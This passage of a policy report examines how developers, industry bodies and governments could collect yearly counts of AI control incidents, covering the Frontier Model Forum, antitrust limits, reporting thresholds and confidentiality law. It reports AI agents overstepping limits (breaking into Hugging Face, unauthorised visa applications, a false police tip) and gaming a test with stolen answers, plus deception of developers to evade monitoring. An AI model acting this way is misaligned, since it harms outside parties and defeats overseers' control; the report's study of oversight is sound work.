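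The main weakness is that simulated results may not carry over to real use. To check this, developers would have to record each model's minor evasions per monitored hour and see whether that rate predicts its later serious incidents. A single developer would need many years to accumulate enough serious incidents for this test, so several would have to pool their records.

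## Industry bodies as collectors, and the limits set by competition law

Frontier developers could pool such records through the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta have since joined. Members use the Forum to warn each other about dangers, which differs from counting incidents. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a second body, which would write rules for reporting incidents. Either body would collect data from direct rivals, and competition law limits what rivals may tell each other.

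### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum's *Our mission* describes a nonprofit that its member companies fund through fees and oversee through a board of their representatives. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) gives its revenue as $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Each of the six companies has one board seat, and most board members work in policy or public affairs. In Norway, by contrast, unions and authorities approve every change to the RNNP method.

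To join the Forum, a company must show that it can develop frontier models or deploy them at scale, has a record of safety work, and intends to contribute. The Forum counts a model as frontier if it outperforms every model that has been in wide use for at least a year. Some Chinese models could probably qualify, since the Forum's director, Chris Meserole, has testified that foreign models trail American ones by only four to six months. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration*, which reports the testimony, notes that the Forum has no startup members and that Elon Musk's AI company has not joined. A count limited to members would therefore miss at least one large American developer and every Chinese one.

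In March 2025, all the members signed an agreement to share safety information. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, sharing is voluntary, only members take part, and lawyers spent much of the previous year working out its scope. The agreement covers three categories:

- **Vulnerabilities** are flaws that could undermine a model's safety or security. Examples are poisoned training data and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards.
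- **Threats** are attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or manipulate it. Members can share who the attackers may be and how they operate.
- **Capabilities of concern** are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to make biological weapons, hacking, or acting autonomously.

Members may use what they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as designing tests or preparing for incidents.

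In February 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information of all these kinds, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. The Forum also used the material to write guidance and build test sets for prompts that have both harmless and dangerous uses in biology and cybersecurity. It says the exchange helped members make their models safer, but gives no example of a specific fix and does not disclose how many warnings each company sent. A few months earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) had found that the details of how members use the agreement were unclear.

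### Why exchanging warnings does not produce a rate

A warning can be useful even if it is the only one a company sends. If Anthropic tells Google about a jailbreak that works on both companies' models, Google can block it that day without knowing how many other jailbreaks Anthropic has found.

The Forum's three categories are suitable for warnings but would not work for counting incidents, because members could report the same incident under more than one. For example, a member could share the break-ins during Anthropic's cybersecurity tests as a capability of concern, because the models acted autonomously, or share the misconfigured test environment as a vulnerability. Either report would alert the other members, but a consistent count would require every company to choose the same category.

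The agreement also has no measure of exposure, and no rule obliges a member to send everything it finds, so a year with few or no reports from one company is weak evidence of safety. The briefs listed in the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* between January 2025 and July 2026 cover subjects such as safety tests, capability thresholds and security practices, but none of them is a tally of incidents.

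In a brief released two days before a NIST workshop in May 2026, the Forum warned that companies would interpret open-ended criteria differently, "undermining comparability and eroding confidence in the data". The brief distinguishes information sharing, which is a continuing, voluntary exchange in several directions, from incident reporting, which is a formal notice to a government body after a specific event. The Forum thinks that near misses and other precursor events should mostly be shared voluntarily, because a broad reporting duty could overwhelm officials with minor cases and discourage companies from sharing early warnings.

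API's scheme fits neither description, because refiners voluntarily send a full year of events to a private body. The Forum states in its slides for the NIST workshop that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting, but that would not prevent it from running a voluntary count. The same brief advises against information-sharing arrangements that accidentally trigger a legal duty to report, and a count would need to avoid this too. A developer might leave a doubtful case out of its total if including it could look like an admission that it should have notified a regulator.

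### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed a self-regulatory body that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. The companies based it on FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees US brokerage firms.

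The comparison with FINRA is only partly apt. FINRA is a private organisation, but federal law requires nearly all firms that deal in securities with the public to belong to it, and a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approves its rules. FINRA can fine or expel firms, and its members must send it quarterly statistics on written customer complaints. The AI companies first wanted a body with federal oversight too. They are now going ahead without it, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). Nothing in the public plans would compel a developer to join. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies have not set out what enforcement powers the body would have.

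According to *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's reporting, the authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for how developers report safety and security incidents, specify how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary commitments, and certify auditors. The planners had not decided whether it would run tests itself or how it would divide the work with the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In late September, they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It does not seem to have launched by early December.

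The plan to write incident-reporting rules matters most for a shared count, because the rules could set a common severity threshold, which the federal guidance leaves to each organisation. But reporting rules can require only individual notices, and none of the accounts of the plan mentions rates, exposure measures or published totals.

Meta and many developers of open models, which anyone can download and run, would probably be outside the first round of assessments. These developers could come under the authority's standards later, because the authority would set the thresholds for which models need assessing. This worries people who think that incumbents would write rules to suit themselves. The chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Some people in the industry fear that the standards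 would create a new barrier to entry, especially for open-model developers. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg reportedly advised President Trump against the idea (Gold, 2026, *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*).

This fear has a precedent. The competition scholar Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*, describes a dispute over the pipes that protect electrical wiring. Makers of steel pipe arranged for their side to vote against approving plastic pipe in a private safety code, regardless of plastic pipe's merits. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that competition law could apply to their conduct, and plastic pipe later became common.

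A shared count would be a weaker barrier than compulsory testing, because filling in a yearly return costs much less than running an evaluation that needs a lot of computing. The definitions could still favour one kind of company. If the count covers only agents running on the developer's own systems, a company that releases open models may report almost nothing, because other people run its models. If it covers every copy of a model, the same company becomes responsible for thousands of systems it can't see. Open-model developers would therefore need a vote on the definitions, even if the authority did not assess their models at first.

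Days after the reports about the authority, six companies signed a separate set of commitments at the White House. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that they promised stronger internal controls and independent audits, with no enforcement mechanism. The signatories were Meta, Nvidia, Musk's company and the three companies planning the authority. This group is closer to the membership a useful incident count would need, and an auditor who already has access to a company's incident records could check that company's total.

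### What either body would have to add

The table compares API's refinery scheme with the two AI bodies.

| | API | Frontier Model Forum | Standards Authority, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common definition of an event | Tier 1 and Tier 2, with about 100 worked examples | None for counting | Would write incident-reporting rules |
| Exposure measure | Hours worked | None | None announced |
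| What companies submit | A full year of events, from companies that choose to take part | Whatever members choose to share | Not decided |
| Published results | Industry totals and rates | None | None announced |

The companies' safety teams work together through the Forum, which has secure channels for confidential material. To collect indicators, it would have to add a definition of an incident with a severity threshold, an exposure measure and a yearly deadline. Members would have to file a return even when they had no incidents, so that readers could distinguish them from companies that failed to report. The Forum would also need staff to question odd entries, as IOGP's secretariat does. None of this requires the large budget that Hassabis wants for testing models, since a few analysts could process returns from a dozen companies.

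The authority's mandate would be closer to the task than the Forum's, but it would start without the Forum's established channels. If it certified auditors, it could require them to compare a sample of a developer's transcripts with the developer's reported count, which would be a stronger check than API has. Its main handicap is that three companies would be enough to agree on a definition but too few for an industry rate, particularly if developers that distrust the authority start a rival scheme with different definitions.

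American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island. INPO regularly sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other operators. The team watches people at work, reviews how the plant is run and grades the plant. The operator's executives receive the findings, but the public does not. Plants also report numerical indicators, such as unplanned automatic shutdowns per 7,000 hours of reactor operation.

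This arrangement can reveal problems that counts miss. An experienced visitor may notice that staff ignore alarms, even at a plant with no recorded events. In AI, researchers from METR and Redwood Research did something similar when they spent three weeks examining OpenAI's monitoring, although they came from outside the industry and published their findings.

INPO also had advantages that AI developers lack. Most American nuclear operators in 1979 were regional monopolies, so an engineer from another utility did not work for a competitor. The operators also expected an accident at any plant to damage them all, and a strong federal regulator backed INPO. A frontier developer would take a much greater commercial risk by letting a rival's engineers inspect its systems, so peer assessment in AI would probably need independent reviewers. Confidential grades would also be of little use to outsiders,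 who would have to trust companies to act on bad ones.

### Why regulators distrust data exchanges between rivals

In both the United States and the EU, companies can break competition law by exchanging information, even if they never agree on a price. In the US, where competition law is called antitrust law, the main provision is section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. In the EU, it is Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Plaintiffs in the US can sue for three times their losses, and the European Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover.

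Companies that want to keep prices high or output low need to know whether the others are doing the same. Suppose three developers would all earn more if each released new models less often, but each is tempted to release early and take the others' customers. If every developer can see its rivals' computing use each month, it can tell when one is secretly preparing an early release and respond before the release pays off. Releasing early is then less tempting, and releases may slow without an explicit agreement.

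This explains why regulators are more suspicious of some data than others. Current figures reveal more about a rival's plans than figures from two years ago, which mostly describe plans it has already carried out. Company-level figures, unlike industry totals, show which company has stopped coordinating with the others. Coordination is hard among fifty similar companies, even with good data, but much easier among three or four. Frontier AI has few leading developers, so it is among the markets that regulators watch most closely.

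In a leading European case, tractor manufacturers in the United Kingdom exchanged sales data through a data-processing company, which collected the figures from vehicle registrations and gave each manufacturer detailed information about its rivals' sales. Four manufacturers made most of the sales in that market. The European Commission prohibited the exchange in 1992, even though it did not include prices. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 1998 because the data reduced the remaining uncertainty about what competitors were doing.

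The tractor case also shows the limits of using a neutral third party. A collector helps only if it withholds what rivals should not see. It can do this by returning only an industry total, so that no company learns another's position directly. Its independence makes almost no difference if it passes on a table with company names. Removing the names helps less when there are few companies, because members may work out which figures belong to whom.

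In *Todd v. Exxon*, an employee accused fourteen oil and petrochemical companies of exchanging detailed pay information to hold salaries down. A US federal appeals court allowed the antitrust suit to proceed in 2001, noting that the data were current and specific, that the companies met to discuss them, and that employees could not see them. Refiners publish leak totals through API without comparable legal trouble, because a count of last year's leaks is of little use for fixing pay or prices.

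### The withdrawn safety zones

For many years, American companies could consult official guidance on which exchanges were unlikely to get them prosecuted. The Department of Justice and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) issued the best-known version in 1996, for health care providers that exchanged prices and costs. A survey fell within a "safety zone" if it met three conditions:

- A third party managed the survey.
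- The data were more than three months old.
- At least five providers contributed to each published figure, none of them made up more than 25% of it, and readers could not identify any provider's data.

Lawyers in other industries used these conditions as a rule of thumb. The Justice Department withdrew the guidance in February 2023 and the FTC followed in July. Officials argued that it had become too permissive, partly because modern software can find patterns in old or aggregated data that people could not find themselves. In December 2024, the two agencies also withdrew their general guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors.

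The withdrawals did not change the law, and judges still decide most cases about information exchange by weighing the likely harm to competition against the benefits. But companies lost a way to be fairly sure in advance that an exchange was legal. As a result, according to Just Security, AI researchers may need a lawyer's detailed review before they can contact a counterpart at another company.

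A count of AI incidents might have failed the old test anyway. Suppose five developers report 12, 5, 4, 2 and 1 control incidents. That meets the minimum of five contributors, but the first developer accounts for half of the total of 24, and the limit was 25%. If only the three planners of the Standards Authority contributed data, no published figure could qualify. The 2000 guidelines also had a safety zone, for collaborations whose participants together held no more than 20% of the market. The combined share of the leading AI developers would almost certainly exceed that.

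### Whether safety data get different treatment

Neither US nor EU competition law has a general exemption for safety data. In 1978, the US Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers could ban competitive bidding because low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. However, judges consider what the information could be used for, and most safety data have little to do with prices or sales.

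Cybersecurity is the clearest case in which American authorities gave safety information special treatment. Companies had hesitated to share details of attacks because their lawyers warned of antitrust risk. In April 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said that antitrust law should not block legitimate sharing of this kind. Their statement could not stop private lawsuits, so in December 2015 Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act, which exempts the exchange of certain information for cybersecurity purposes from antitrust law. The Act has needed renewal, and ArcaMax reports that a draft House bill on AI would extend it through the 2035 financial year. The Act protects companies that exchange evidence of a hacking campaign, but it would not clearly cover a count of AI agents that exceeded their instructions.

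European chemicals law sets a more useful limit for an AI scheme by letting competitors share information about a hazard but not about the scale of their businesses. Companies that register the same chemical must share the results of animal tests so that nobody repeats them, but they must not exchange production capacities, production or sales volumes, or market shares.

A competition regulator would probably be more concerned about the exposure measure in an incident rate than about the incident count. Exposure measures such as agent-hours, tokens and training compute are much closer to production volumes, while the number of times an agent broke a limit is unlikely to help developers coordinate their prices or releases.

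A collector could reduce the risk by gathering exposure figures once a year, never showing one member's figures to another, and publishing only the industry's rate. Each developer could calculate its own rate privately and compare it with the industry's. This would be much safer than a monthly dashboard that every member can see.

Safety cooperation can also become a cover for competing less on safety. In 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. The companies had legitimate reasons to discuss the technology, but they also reached an understanding that none would clean emissions better than the law required. AI developers who meet to define "monitored activity" could slip into a similar understanding about how much monitoring is enough. Independent committee members and published minutes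 would make this harder.

### The proposed exemption for AI

Meserole has told Congress that the Forum's members were cautious even about discussing how to identify distillation (training one model on a stronger model's outputs) and have not discussed how to counter it. In his written evidence to a House subcommittee, *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), he asked for clear guidance on what companies may share under antitrust and export control law.

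The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July 2026 by members of both parties, would go further. It would let companies exchange information about six kinds of AI risk without breaking antitrust law. One of them is the potential for AI to substantially reduce people's ability to oversee, control or shut it down. The bill would also let companies agree to delay a model for safety reasons if they first notify the Justice Department.

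To qualify for the exemption, companies would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, and they would have to prove this if sued. Recipients would need internal controls that limit other uses of the information. The bill would not permit exchanges of price or cost information.

A shared incident count would probably fit within these terms, but only narrowly. The worst control incidents clearly concern human oversight, but a false tip to the police may not, so a complete count might include events outside the exemption. A developer that advertised its low incident rate could weaken its claim that safety was its only purpose. Token counts might also qualify as cost information, because rivals could use them to estimate how much a company spends on computing.

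AIP's page tracking the bill, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action after its introduction on 23 July, and the bill does not appear to have become law. The agencies could also issue their own guidance, as they did for cybersecurity. When Just Security published its analysis, the agencies had sought comments on replacing the 2000 guidelines but had issued nothing on AI security.

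People disagree about how much cooperation on safety current antitrust law prevents. The Just Security article calls fear of antitrust law a central reason why developers do not cooperate more, but says commercial pressure and personal rivalries may also play a part. Its authors helped develop the legislative proposal and support the bill. The antitrust lawyer Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests.

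For a yearly count, Miller's view seems closer to the truth. Companies can ask the Justice Department to review a plan and say whether it intends to bring a challenge. Just Security objects that this often takes months. That delay is a serious problem for researchers who have found a dangerous flaw and need to warn a rival immediately, but a minor one for a scheme that would collect the previous year's incidents each spring. The developers could submit the definitions, the form and a sample of the published table, and wait for an answer before sending any data.

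## Governments as collectors

A government collector would avoid much of the competition-law problem, because developers would be reporting to a public body, not exchanging data with their rivals. If the law let it demand reports, it could also collect data from developers that would never join an industry scheme. The four public bodies in this table have very different powers to demand reports.

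| Body | Legal power over developers | What it receives now | What it publishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | None; relies on voluntary agreements | Models to test and, since October 2026, voluntary incident notices | Guidance and some model evaluations |
| UK AI Security Institute | None; relies on voluntary agreements | Models to test, often before release | Research and some model evaluations |
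| EU AI Office | Can demand information and test models; fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover | Reports of serious incidents, safety documents | Guidance, but no incident counts |
| California Office of Emergency Services | Developers must report to it; the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation | Reports of critical safety incidents, summaries of some risk assessments | A yearly report, starting in 2027 |

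The American centre, part of NIST, had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) by October 2026. Neither it nor the British institute can make a developer hand over a model or an incident record. The British institute would also have to count some of its own incidents, since it was the operator when Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during the institute's tests.

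The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models in August 2026. Those developers have had to report serious incidents since August 2025. California's Office of Emergency Services, which mostly coordinates the response to wildfires and earthquakes, began collecting AI incident reports in January 2026, when the state's frontier AI law, SB 53, took effect. The largest developers also send it summaries, normally every three months, of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use internally.

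### Reporting thresholds and deadlines

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets fixed deadlines for these reports. Meta declined to sign, but the Act still requires it to report serious incidents.

| Rule | Event | First report due |
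|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days after the developer discovers it |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Critical safety incident | 72 hours after the developer determines that it occurred |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
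| EU Code of Practice | Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model | 5 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Death of a person | 10 days |
| EU Code of Practice | Serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 15 days |

The Code's deadlines run from the day the developer learns that its model was involved. Developers must update an unresolved case at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

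The definition of a critical safety incident matters more than the state deadlines. California, New York and Illinois all use the same definition, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). It has four categories, three of which require actual harm. Depending on the category, that harm ranges from a bodily injury to an event that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer to get around controls or monitoring.

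When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, nobody was hurt, so only the deception category could apply. California officials said the breach did not meet the threshold. Arnold and Llerena's analysis suggests why, although it is their own reading and not the officials'. An incident in this category has to meet three conditions at once:

- The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer. OpenAI's models bypassed restrictions and tried to complete a test with stolen answers, but they may simply have used every means available without hiding anything.
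- The deception must fall outside an evaluation meant to elicit it. This condition is arguably met, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills in a sealed environment and had not planned for an attack on a real company.
- The behaviour must demonstrate a materially increased risk of catastrophe. This is the hardest to satisfy, since the breach caused limited financial loss and no injuries.

The second and third conditions are questions about the event, but the first may depend on what a model intended, which a developer might need weeks to investigate. Arnold and Llerena object that the law therefore requires a developer to report only once it knows the answers, even though the purpose of a report is to find them.

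OpenAI did notify EU authorities about the breach, most likely because the Code has a separate category for serious cybersecurity breaches, which requires neither an injury nor deception. OpenAI may also have been cautious because the Commission would gain the power to impose fines days later.

California's threshold would also exclude most of the other incidents of 2026. Anthropic's visa applications, break-ins and false tip came to 3, 7 or 28 events, depending on the counting rule. Under California's definition, the count would probably be zero whichever rule was used, because nobody was injured and the false tip deceived the police, not Anthropic.

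A count of zero would also provide little reassurance about the worst events. Even if developers reported everything, two years without a report to California would still be consistent, at 95% confidence, with an average of up to 1.5 reportable incidents a year.

### The federal steps of October 2026

President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, in early October 2026. On 9 October, after Anthropic had told the task force about the visa applications and other incidents, its leaders said that AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". They called this a national security obligation and said it was not optional. Curi and colleagues point out that the leaders did not explain how the government would enforce the demand or penalise a company that ignored it. The statement also cited no law and did not define "incident" or "immediately".

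Six days later, the task force held its first official meeting and adopted a charter. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that this began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for settling how the government should handle the technology. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks, jailbreaks and other problems. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risk that will cover "model control and accountability". The task force did not discuss new laws or rules.

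The guidance from NIST, the NSA and CISA followed on 16 October. Its last three practices are to coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. According to Hoefer, it creates channels for developers to report control incidents and near misses to the three agencies. Reporting is voluntary. Johnson (2026) adds in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the agencies want companies to work more with independent auditors, who could eventually check a developer's count.

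The two federal efforts cover overlapping but different sets of incidents. Michael's system includes jailbreaks, but under the guidance, an action directed by an attacker is not a control incident. A developer that followed both sets of instructions could therefore send the government two different totals.

Even the agencies behind the guidance describe control incidents inconsistently. The guidance counts an incident whether or not it affects anyone outside the company. In a press release four days later, the NSA (2026) described control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An agent that disabled its own monitoring but touched no outside system would clearly meet the first description but might not meet the second. The difference may only be loose wording in a press release, but a counting rule needs to be precise about which incidents it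 includes.

Requiring developers to report every incident could also produce more reports than officials can read. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. At half an hour each, 20,000 reports would take one official 10,000 hours, or between five and six years of work. For a yearly indicator, developers could instead classify the minor events themselves and submit totals, as refiners do, and send full accounts of only the serious ones.

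These totals would mostly reflect what automated monitors had noticed. Johnson reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress that frontier companies now rely almost entirely on AI systems to watch their models during tests. An official who receives a low count would therefore need to know how well the monitors work.

Turning a federal demand into a working rule can take years. In 2022, Congress passed a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report substantial cyber incidents to CISA within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). CISA missed the date Congress had set for the final rule and then aimed for September 2026. The rule was still awaiting White House review on 10 November, according to Mascellino's *CISA Expands Incident Reporting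 Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (2026). The rule concerns cyber incidents, so it would miss control incidents such as the false tip to the police.

NIST is also still working out how a federal scheme should operate. After its May workshop, it listed incident information sharing as future work, along with dividing responsibilities among developers, deployers and users. That division would determine who reports an incident when one company made the model and another runs it.

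None of these steps commits the government to publishing anything. Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #79* that the White House announced a framework in August for evaluating the capabilities of frontier models but decided not to release it. The agencies that receive incident reports have similar reasons for secrecy, since the reports may describe software flaws that attackers could use. Yearly totals would reveal much less, but someone would have to decide to release them.

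### The Singapore and OECD schemes

Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international pilot for AI incident reporting on 28 October 2026, at a virtual meeting of 22 countries and the European Commission. AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026) reports that interested countries would agree on a common set of incident categories and on what information to share. They would then explore ways to collect and exchange that information securely, and find out what works before considering a wider framework.

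Wong bases his approach on aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as accidents. He also wants reports from the businesses and governments that use AI, because they see serious failures that may not trigger any existing reporting duty. These reports would cover events that developers never learn about, but they would be harder to turn into a rate, because one company may have millions of users and nobody knows what share of them would report a failure.

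Common categories would be the pilot's most useful product, even if few countries joined. Without them, the same break-in could be classified as a cybersecurity breach in Europe and a control incident in Washington, and fit no category in California. However, nearly all frontier developers are American or Chinese, so a pilot without those two governments would depend on whatever information the companies chose to send abroad.

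The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly wealthy countries, runs an international reporting scheme for AI developers. It grew out of the Hiroshima Process, which the G7 countries began in 2023 and which led to a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. The scheme opened in February 2025. Organisations answer a questionnaire about how they follow the code, covering subjects such as risk assessment, information security and incident management, and the OECD publishes the answers under their names. Twenty organisations took part in the first round, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

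The framework has a common form and companies willing to publish their answers by name, both of which a shared count needs. But the answers describe policies, so a company can explain how it handles incidents without revealing how many it had, and nobody has to verify what it writes. It would be simple in principle to add a few numerical questions, such as how many control incidents a company had and what share of agent activity it monitors. Some companies might then stop answering, since participation is voluntary.

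The OECD also maintains a database of AI incidents, which it compiles largely from news reports. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* cites OECD data showing that incidents rose almost 50% between April and October 2025. This figure does not depend on companies' willingness to report, but it reflects press attention as well as incidents. The database would also miss a control incident that a developer kept to itself.

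### GovAI's recommendations

The public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, the AI developers, the companies that agents had breached, and government evaluators. Several jurisdictions already had mandatory reporting rules, and GovAI takes this as a sign that those rules have important gaps. Its September 2026 brief makes seven recommendations, including a trial of safe harbours, which are legal promises to protect people who report in good faith.

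GovAI's first recommendation is to make developers report near misses, while the Frontier Model Forum (2026) prefers voluntary reporting. A duty to report any foreseeable risk could cover almost every test run, but purely voluntary reporting would produce numbers that nobody can compare. Norway's regulator avoids this choice by naming specific events to report, such as a ship on a collision course. An AI equivalent might be an agent that gets out of a sealed test environment but reaches no outside system.

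GovAI would also include incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. This is probably the most important change for a shared count, because the Hugging Face breach, Anthropic's break-ins and the visa applications all happened during evaluations.

Another proposal is to have independent investigators examine sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The CSB did this at Texas City and found near misses that operators had not reported. An investigator could similarly discover that an AI developer had recorded several separate failures as one event. According to GovAI, even the EU's rules do not require an outside investigation.

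GovAI wants more reliable ways to trace an agent to the company running it. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and OpenAI disclosed five days later that its models were responsible. If the developer in such a case did not come forward, the victim could report the attack, but nobody could add it to the right company's total. GovAI would also specify which data developers must preserve. Without old transcripts, a developer can't recalculate last year's rate after it improves its monitoring.

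The remaining recommendation is that developers plan fixes for failures, someone checks that the plans were carried out, and the whole industry receives the lessons. A yearly total would not provide those lessons, so a government collector would also need to publish written accounts of incidents, as IOGP does.

### Power to compel or access by consent

Governments can use legal power to get reports from companies that would prefer to stay silent, but this also gives the companies a reason to report as little as possible. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) treats learning about safety and holding companies accountable as alternative goals for a reporting scheme. A body that fines companies pursues accountability, and the people who write reports for it will word them with fines in mind.

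The events of late 2026 gave developers some grounds for fear. Anthropic found the visa applications itself and reported them to the government. The Super Intelligence Force issued a public statement about "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems" on the same day the company contacted it. The task force had good reason to be angry, but another developer could conclude that searching old transcripts could get it into trouble. Arnold and Llerena similarly point out that voluntary disclosure exposes cooperative companies to more scrutiny than others.

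In November, California sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports that the state alleges OpenAI lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the attack. OpenAI had published 19 cases by mid-October. The two figures may count different things, but developers will be more reluctant to supply counts once a state has used one to accuse a developer.

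Mandatory reporting does not guarantee complete reports either. Norway's regulator finds injuries that are missing from its official forms by checking company data against other records, and no AI regulator has comparable records to check against.

A testing institute depends on developers' cooperation. Developers let it examine unreleased models and discuss weaknesses with it because they expect help in fixing them. If the institute ranked companies by incident rate, the company in last place could refuse to cooperate the next year, and readers would lose the figures they most needed. The institute might never publish a ranking because its staff know this could happen.

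The record so far fits this explanation but does not prove it. In 2025, the American centre published an unflattering comparison of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with named American ones. Anyone could download DeepSeek's models, so the centre did not risk losing access to them. The British institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the same year, drew on tests of more than 30 models but mostly charted how quickly models in general were improving.

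An institute could more safely publish an industry total, since it wouldn't show which company did worst. A regulator could reduce developers' fear by using the yearly count only for statistics and investigating serious incidents through another process, although developers would have to trust it to keep the two separate. Alternatively, a separate statistical agency with no power to punish anyone could handle the count.

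### The closest to yearly figures

Of the four bodies in the table, California's Office of Emergency Services is the closest to publishing yearly figures. From January 2027, SB 53 requires it to produce an annual report for the legislature and the governor, with anonymised, aggregated information about the critical safety incidents it has reviewed. The other three have no such obligation. New York's law also provides for annual reports, but developers' duties under it are only about to begin.

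California's first reports will probably contain very few incidents, and perhaps none. The office mainly needs a lower threshold. The legislature could adopt the federal definition of a control incident and add severity classes, so that the state's count would include the break-ins as well as catastrophes. Arnold and Llerena would give officials the power to investigate and to refine the rules as they learn which incidents matter.

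The office also needs regular reports from every developer, even those with no incidents. At present, a company files a report only when it decides that an incident qualifies. Arnold and Llerena favour periodic reports because they cost companies less and leave staff free to deal with an incident as it happens. The office could also use a yearly form to collect agent-hours and monitored hours, which SB 53 does not require. Both figures would have to cover a developer's operations worldwide, because an agent that a Californian company runs in a Texas data centre can break into a system in France.

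Another weakness is that SB 53 lets the office accept a federal reporting scheme in place of its own, even if that scheme sends nothing to the state. If Michael's system became the substitute, developers would have less paperwork, but California could lose the reports it needs for its annual figures.

The EU AI Office has a broader threshold and stronger powers, and could probably produce a more informative total if the Commission decided to publish one. The main obstacle is that the AI Act restricts what officials may disclose about the companies that report to them. The Act lets the Commission share confidential information with countries outside the EU that sign a suitable agreement. Without such sharing, California and the EU would receive separate reports of the same incident, and anyone who added their totals would count it twice.

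## Keeping submissions confidential when there are few contributors

California's annual reports will leave out company names, and the EU restricts what officials may disclose. But a figure can identify a company even without its name, particularly when only a few companies contribute. The US offshore oil industry has faced this problem in SafeOCS, a reporting scheme in which the safety regulator pays for data collection but does not see the reports.

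The regulator is the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), part of the Interior Department. It launched SafeOCS in May 2015, five years after the Deepwater Horizon blowout killed eleven people in the Gulf of Mexico. The Bureau of Transportation Statistics (BTS), a statistical agency in the Transportation Department, holds the reports and, according to BTS's *About SafeOCS*, runs the scheme independently.

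### What the law forbids

BTS can promise confidentiality because of the *Confidential Information Protection and Statistical Efficiency Act of 2002*, known as CIPSEA. An agency that collects data under this law may use it only for statistics. Collia and Moreau (2019), in *SafeOCS Industry Safety Data*, explain what that means for a company's report:

- No agency can use it for enforcement or to develop regulations.
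- Courts can't demand it, and nobody can introduce it as evidence.
- Journalists and others can't obtain it through a freedom-of-information request.

The company can consent to wider use. An official or contractor who wilfully discloses a report without permission commits a felony punishable by up to five years in prison, a fine of up to $250,000, or both (FindLaw's *44 U.S.C. § 3572*).

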